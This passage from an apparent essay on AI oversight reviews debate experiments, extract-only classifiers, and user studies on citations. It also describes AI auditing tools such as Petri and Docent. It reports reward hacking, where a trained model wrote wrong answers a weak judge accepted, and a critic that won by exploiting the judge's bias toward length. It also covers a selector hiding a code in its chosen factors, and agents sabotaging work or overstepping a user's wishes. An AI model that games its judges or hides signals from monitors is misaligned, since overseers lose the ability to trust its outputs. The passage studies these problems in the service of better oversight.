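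In this experiment, selecting the more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, where no opponent could contradict a wrong answer. In debates, persuasiveness apparently helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer.

Khan and colleagues report an experiment in an appendix that is relevant to anyone designing a notice of reasons. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates with quotations only, arguments only, or both. It was most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only. The arguments gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. The researchers kept arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read, so nobody knows whether human judges would also do better without them.

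### Debate without a hidden text

Khan and colleagues warn that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which its answer is right. The debaters' advantage over the judge was also artificial, since it came only from having read the text.

Later experiments support this caution. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Kenton and others from 2024, in which debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from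 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference.

That is a real improvement, but 57.6 per cent is not far above chance and is far below 88. The tasks differed too much to tell how much of the gap is due to the missing quotations. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9, though that drop was not quite statistically significant.

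*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) helps explain the mixed results. It found that debate helps a weak judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. It also cites a 2025 study of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger. An adversarial format may not suit the weakest judges. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest judges did 6.3 per cent better when the two models worked through their disagreement step by step than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

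Developers can also use debate as a training method. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. The judge saw the model's written solution but not its private reasoning. When the judge had only the solution, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic largely prevented this and raised peak accuracy from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for training on the correct answers.

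The critic also needed a word limit. In early runs without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, although Kenton and colleagues note that such limits can stop the critic from explaining a subtle error. A judge that decides only from what it is shown can still be manipulated by how the evidence is presented.

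### The price in accuracy

FRESH most directly measures how much performance a classifier loses when most of the input is hidden from it. The table shows the best version's F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Task | Share of text shown | Full text | Extract only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
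| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Whole film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Questions about a passage | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss is smallest for long film reviews, which repeat their verdict, and largest for single sentences, where a fifth of the text may be three or four words. These were small models from 2020, and current ones might lose less.

A small loss of accuracy can also be misleading. On the questions about a passage, the classifier did nearly as well with the extract as with the full text, but people who saw the extract were right only 69 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for extracts that other people had chosen. The classifier was not very good at this task even with the full text, so its accuracy could not fall much, and its extracts often left out what a person needed to check the answer.

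In the debates about stories, this requirement lowered AI judges' scores by about 17 points and probably lowered people's scores very little. It can instead lead Arthur to answer "Don't know!" more often. An agency could pass those cases to a caseworker, which takes staff time but avoids a decision on weak evidence.

### Decisions that could work this way

This design best suits decisions in which a clear rule depends on a few facts in a long file. A housing agency could use one program to find the page showing the applicant's income and a second program, given only that page, to apply the income limit. The notice would then show exactly what the second program received. If the page was a payslip that turned out to be somebody else's, the refusal would have no basis left. The agency could decide again using the applicant's tax return, but it would have to show that return, much as the Securities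 and Exchange Commission had to state its new reason after *Chenery*.

An applicant should also be able to add evidence. If the first program overlooks a document that exempts her from the income limit, the second will never receive it. The agency could run a second selector that picks out only grounds for approval, or let the applicant choose some pages herself. For harder cases, two models could argue for and against approval using verified quotations from the file, and a caseworker could judge. Many case files are much longer than a short story, and Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate works with evidence of that length.

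These systems are less suited to refusals based on missing evidence. If an insurer refuses a scan because the patient's file shows no physiotherapy in the last six weeks, an extract from the file cannot prove that the record is missing. The insurer would have to show the result of a search of the whole file, and the doctor would have to trust the search or repeat it.

Credit scoring fits badly for a different reason. Many small factors add up to the score, so a predictor that saw only two or three would be less accurate. A selector that chose different factors for each applicant could also use the choice as a code, as Merlin did with education and working hours. An ordinary scorecard prevents this by using the same factors for everyone.

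If the second part is a language model, it can still draw on what it learned in training, so hiding the rest of the file does not strictly limit it to the evidence shown. For example, it may have learned associations with an applicant's name or neighbourhood. The agency could remove those details from the extract when the rule doesn't need them. For a simple income limit, it could replace the model with a line of ordinary code, which has no learned associations.

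## Whether people and AI auditors check better when given evidence

Limiting a system to the evidence it shows helps an overseer only if somebody examines that evidence. Several experiments have tested whether people examine it, and the most useful ones also measure how many wrong answers people accept.

### Citations and trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online for *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*. Each participant typed ten questions of their own into a website and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some people saw answers with no citations, others with one or five. The citations linked either to relevant web pages or to random ones the site had found for earlier participants' questions.

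Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, politics and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. The increase from random citations may be due to chance, since its standard error is roughly 0.1, although the paper's abstract states that even random citations increased trust. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

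Participants could hover over a citation to see its web address, and did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8 per cent). They rated those answers lower on average. When the citations they checked were random, they trusted the answer about as much as one with no citations. This may be because the address was enough to reveal an irrelevant source, or only because sceptical people check more. Discovering a random citation did not noticeably reduce their trust in later answers.

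The higher trust may be justified, since ChatGPT probably answered most of these questions correctly, but the researchers did not grade its answers. Testing whether evidence helps people catch errors requires questions with known answers.

### Accepting and rejecting wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. A fictional AI called Theta suggested an answer to each question and was right half the time. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with links to three real and mostly accurate web pages, some with both, and some with neither. The table shows the percentage of questions people answered correctly.

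| What came with the AI's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
| Links | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9 | 23.1 |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. But even with links and no explanation, people accepted 68 per cent of the wrong answers.

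On these figures, adding an explanation to the links improves people's overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, people would score 69 per cent with links alone and 74 per cent with both, assuming they treated it as they treated Theta. A company that looked only at overall accuracy would therefore include the explanation, even though it makes people accept more of the AI's errors.

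*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test with 80 online workers, divided into five groups of 16. Each worker judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia and had tried to make them hard to check. Workers who saw only the claims were right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for those who also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs and 74 per cent for those who saw an explanation from GPT-3.5. Workers took about one minute per claim with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the paragraphs.

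The averages are similar, but splitting the claims by whether GPT-3.5's explanation gave the right verdict reveals a large difference. The explanation was right on 78 per cent of the claims. The table shows the percentage of claims in each group that workers judged correctly.

| What workers saw | GPT-3.5's verdict right | GPT-3.5's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
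| Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73 | 56 |

When GPT-3.5's verdict was wrong, workers who read its explanation did worse than workers with no help. Reading the paragraphs as well as the explanation took as long as reading the paragraphs alone and did not significantly reduce this harm, although groups of 16 are too small to rule out a useful effect. Showing workers arguments for both sides, much like a one-round debate, prevented the harm but lost more than half of the benefit when GPT-3.5 was right. The explanation and the paragraphs also differ in more than the type of evidence, because only the explanation included a verdict.

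### The verifiability argument

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it makes the AI's answer easier to verify. They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI says only that there is a route through it, a person has to solve the maze or take the AI's word for it. If the AI draws the route, the person can check it in seconds by tracing it. If the drawn route hits a wall, though, that doesn't prove that no route exists.

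An explanation of this kind can make even an inaccurate AI useful. Suppose a person working alone is right 80 per cent of the time and the AI is right 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let her recognise every correct answer. She accepts those and solves the other cases herself, so her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. Fok and Weld call this complementary performance, meaning that the person and the AI together are more accurate than either one alone.

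Most explanations in earlier research do not let a reader check an AI's answer from the explanation alone. Software might highlight the words that led it to classify a film review as positive, but a reader would still need the rest of the review to know whether the classification was right. By contrast, if software answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence in a trustworthy source that gives his birthplace, the reader can confirm the answer from that sentence.

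Fok and Weld reviewed 29 experimental comparisons and judged that in five of them the explanations let people verify the AI's answer. In all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Three of the other 24 also showed this advantage, but in those three, people also achieved it when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were published, which could have influenced their judgments.

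The experiments by Si and colleagues and Kim and colleagues came later and provide a separate test. GPT-3.5 alone would have scored 78 per cent on the Wikipedia claims, more than the workers scored with either its explanations or the paragraphs. The result with explanations follows from the argument, because they gave workers little to check the verdict against. The paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 per cent of the claims, but probably did not help more because there was too much to read. Ten paragraphs came to nearly 1,900 words, and workers who spent two and a half minutes on a claim must have skimmed them.

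People who saw Theta's links without an explanation were right 52.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for Theta alone. The gain was small partly because participants opened a link for only about a quarter of the answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, those who opened a link were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who did not, and they spent about twice as long on the question. People chose whether to click, so the links may not have caused the whole difference.

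Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to a single decision. A route through the maze can be valid however the software found it. Faithfulness still matters to people contesting a decision, such as the home-care client.

Users also often mistake a system's justification of an answer for an account of how it reached that answer. In an earlier part of their study, Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while using ChatGPT. Nine treated its explanations as at least partly such an account. One said that a citation "kind of implies" that the information came from that source, an assumption that the planting tests have shown to be unsafe.

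### How often people open a source

People check even less in everyday use. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18 per cent of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, and people clicked on a source it cited in about 1 per cent of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of visits to pages with an overview and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one.

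The 1 per cent figure is probably slightly too low. The researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview, and they collected the overviews in April, by which time some could have changed. Many searches also need no checking, because little depends on the answer. But in their audit, Xu and colleagues found that the average overview made about 13 claims, and that 11 per cent of claims lacked proper support. That is more than one doubtful claim per overview on average, and hardly anyone opens the source they would need to check it.

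MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* describes a leaked OpenAI file with similar figures. ChatGPT displayed links to one of the most successful pages 610,775 times, and users clicked 4,238 times, or 0.69 per cent of the time. The click rate for most other pages was 0.1 per cent or less.

Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. Students clicked on about 12 per cent of ChatGPT's references, which attracted the most attention. The students were still satisfied with most answers, including those from systems with poor references.

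The measures in these studies differ, but the rates rise sharply as people have more reason to check.

| Situation | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday ChatGPT use, one successful page | Clicks per link displayed | 0.69% |
| Everyday Google searches with an AI Overview | Visits with a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| Rating trust in answers to one's own questions | Cited answers checked with the mouse | 9.8% |
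| Students judging ChatGPT's accuracy | References clicked | About 12% |
| Paid participants answering hard questions | Answers for which they opened a link | 25.8% |
| Participants thinking aloud in a study | Answers for which they opened a link | 63.8% |

The studies in the last two rows come from the same research group. Participants in the last study knew that researchers were studying how they used the answers, which may have made them unusually careful. A laboratory study can therefore greatly overestimate how much a citation will prompt people to check answers once a product is on sale.

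### When evidence leads to better checking

People seem to be much better at spotting a wrong answer when the explanation gives them a reason to doubt it. Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People were right 30.3 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7 per cent when it did not. This comparison rests on only three questions with contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. But contradictions were also the most common reason that workers in the study by Si and colleagues gave for correctly rejecting an explanation. Models will probably contradict themselves less often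 as they improve, which would leave people without this clue to the remaining errors.

The length of the evidence matters too. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a tool called BLIP, which finds a small part of a document that is enough to support a model's answer. In the paper's test, eight people compared BLIP's extracts with longer passages from a search system. They said BLIP showed the right amount of information 82 per cent of the time, and rated the search passages only 3.1 out of 5 for usefulness. One complained that a passage looked "more like a search result" than an explanation of the answer. When the evidence was inadequate, participants often went back to searching the document for keywords. These are opinions from a very small group, and the study did not measure whether short extracts helped people catch more errors.

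Experts given short, well-organised evidence may still not act on it if checking takes effort. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface for researchers that splits an AI's answer into claims and matches each with evidence from the original papers. The interface also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, which ordinary citations cannot do. Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers corrected AI-written text about Mars missions using this interface and, for comparison, an ordinary one that showed the source text for each highlighted sentence.

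The claim-by-claim evidence lowered the researchers' trust in the AI, but they relied on its text just as much when editing. *PaperTrail* attributes this continued reliance partly to time pressure. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the four papers were 11 to 16 pages each. Participants also had to be unfamiliar with those papers, so their scientific training was of limited help. The result shows that distrust alone does not lead to corrections, because somebody still has to find out what is wrong.

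Doctors did better in a 2025 pilot study, *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*. They reviewed the records of heart failure patients using AI summaries that linked key details to the original notes. Those who relied on the summaries often finished faster and were no less accurate. The pilot tested the summaries and links together, so it does not show how much the links contributed. The task was also favourable, because the doctors knew what to look for and each link led to a specific note. The clinicians who saw heatmaps on X-rays were experts too, but they had to work out what a highlighted area meant.

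Evidence therefore seems most useful when it is short enough to read and the reader has the knowledge to judge it, the time to look, and a reason to. This conclusion is tentative because it comes from comparing studies with different people and tasks. A housing agency could test it by planting errors in case files and giving caseworkers either the decisive line or ten pages of documents, with and without a deadline.

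### AI auditors that quote transcripts

An AI system can read far more evidence than a person, and companies already use AI systems to check other AI systems. Anthropic launched Petri, a free testing tool, in October 2025. An auditor model holds simulated conversations with the model being tested, and a judge model scores the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. Anthropic says the tool then picks out the most worrying transcripts for people to review. The first trial tested 14 models with 111 sets of starting instructions. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

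According to HackerNoon, the judge first extracts important passages from the transcript and then bases its analysis on them, which reduces the risk of invented details. Ordinary software can check whether a quoted passage appears in the transcript, and a reviewer can read the text around it. If the passage shows the tested model lying, the finding is sound regardless of how the judge reached it. But a quotation cannot show an omission, such as an agent not telling the user that it deleted a file.

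Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, analyses transcripts of AI agents. A transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, as long as a novel. Docent works through a series of reading steps and writes a report, and a user can trace each claim back to the original transcripts. According to Transluce's documentation, each step can cite only the material it received directly. If one step summarises 500 transcripts and the next groups the summaries, the second can cite the summaries but not the transcripts. To check the transcripts, the user has to go back through the first step.

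Researchers can sometimes confirm a finding by acting on it. Docent found that agents taking a cybersecurity test called InterCode were trying to use software packages that were not installed. When Transluce installed them, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 68.6 to 78 per cent. This improvement is much stronger evidence than a quotation because it shows that the missing packages had caused some of the failures.

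An invented example shows how quotations save time. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sabotage, and a judge flags 90 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others. It flags 244 transcripts, of which only 45 contain sabotage. If each finding comes with a quotation that takes a minute to check, a person can check all 244 in about four hours. The quotations don't reveal the five cases the judge missed.

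### How people validate AI auditors

The UK AI Security Institute advises people who scan transcripts with AI to compare a sample of the AI's results with human labels. One labeler may be enough for an objective question, such as whether an agent wrote valid code. Questions of judgment, such as whether an output was harmful, may need several.

Published error rates are scarce and can rest on very small samples. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used three AI judges, each looking for one kind of behaviour in which an agent goes beyond what the user wanted. One person checked ten transcripts per judge in Docent without seeing the judge's verdicts, and agreed with one judge on seven of the ten. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 per cent. The researchers also deliberately included borderline cases,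 so even a larger sample chosen this way would not represent ordinary transcripts. They describe the check as a way to detect serious faults in the judges, not to measure error rates precisely.

The researchers attribute the disagreements to the human annotator, who misread the instructions and apparently ignored behaviour that seemed too minor to count. This may well be right, but a second annotator would have made the explanation more convincing. Two other transcripts did not contain enough evidence for the annotator to tell whether the behaviour had occurred.

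AI help can also influence the people who are meant to check independently. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026), 71 people looked for faults in generative AI, both with and without help from AI agents. With help, they carried out significantly more successful attacks and explored a wider range of problems. But the agents' suggestions could narrow what people tried next, and the agents' verdicts affected how people judged the results. An annotator validating an AI judge should therefore see the transcript before the judge's verdict and quotations.

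To find the cases the judge missed, annotators also need to read transcripts it did not flag. Random sampling works badly when the behaviour is rare. In the sabotage example, reading 300 unflagged transcripts at random would give only about a 14 per cent chance of finding any of the five missed cases. Researchers could more efficiently add 100 transcripts known to contain sabotage and count how many the judge flags. If it flagged 90, they could estimate that it misses about 10 per cent of similar cases, give or take six percentage points.
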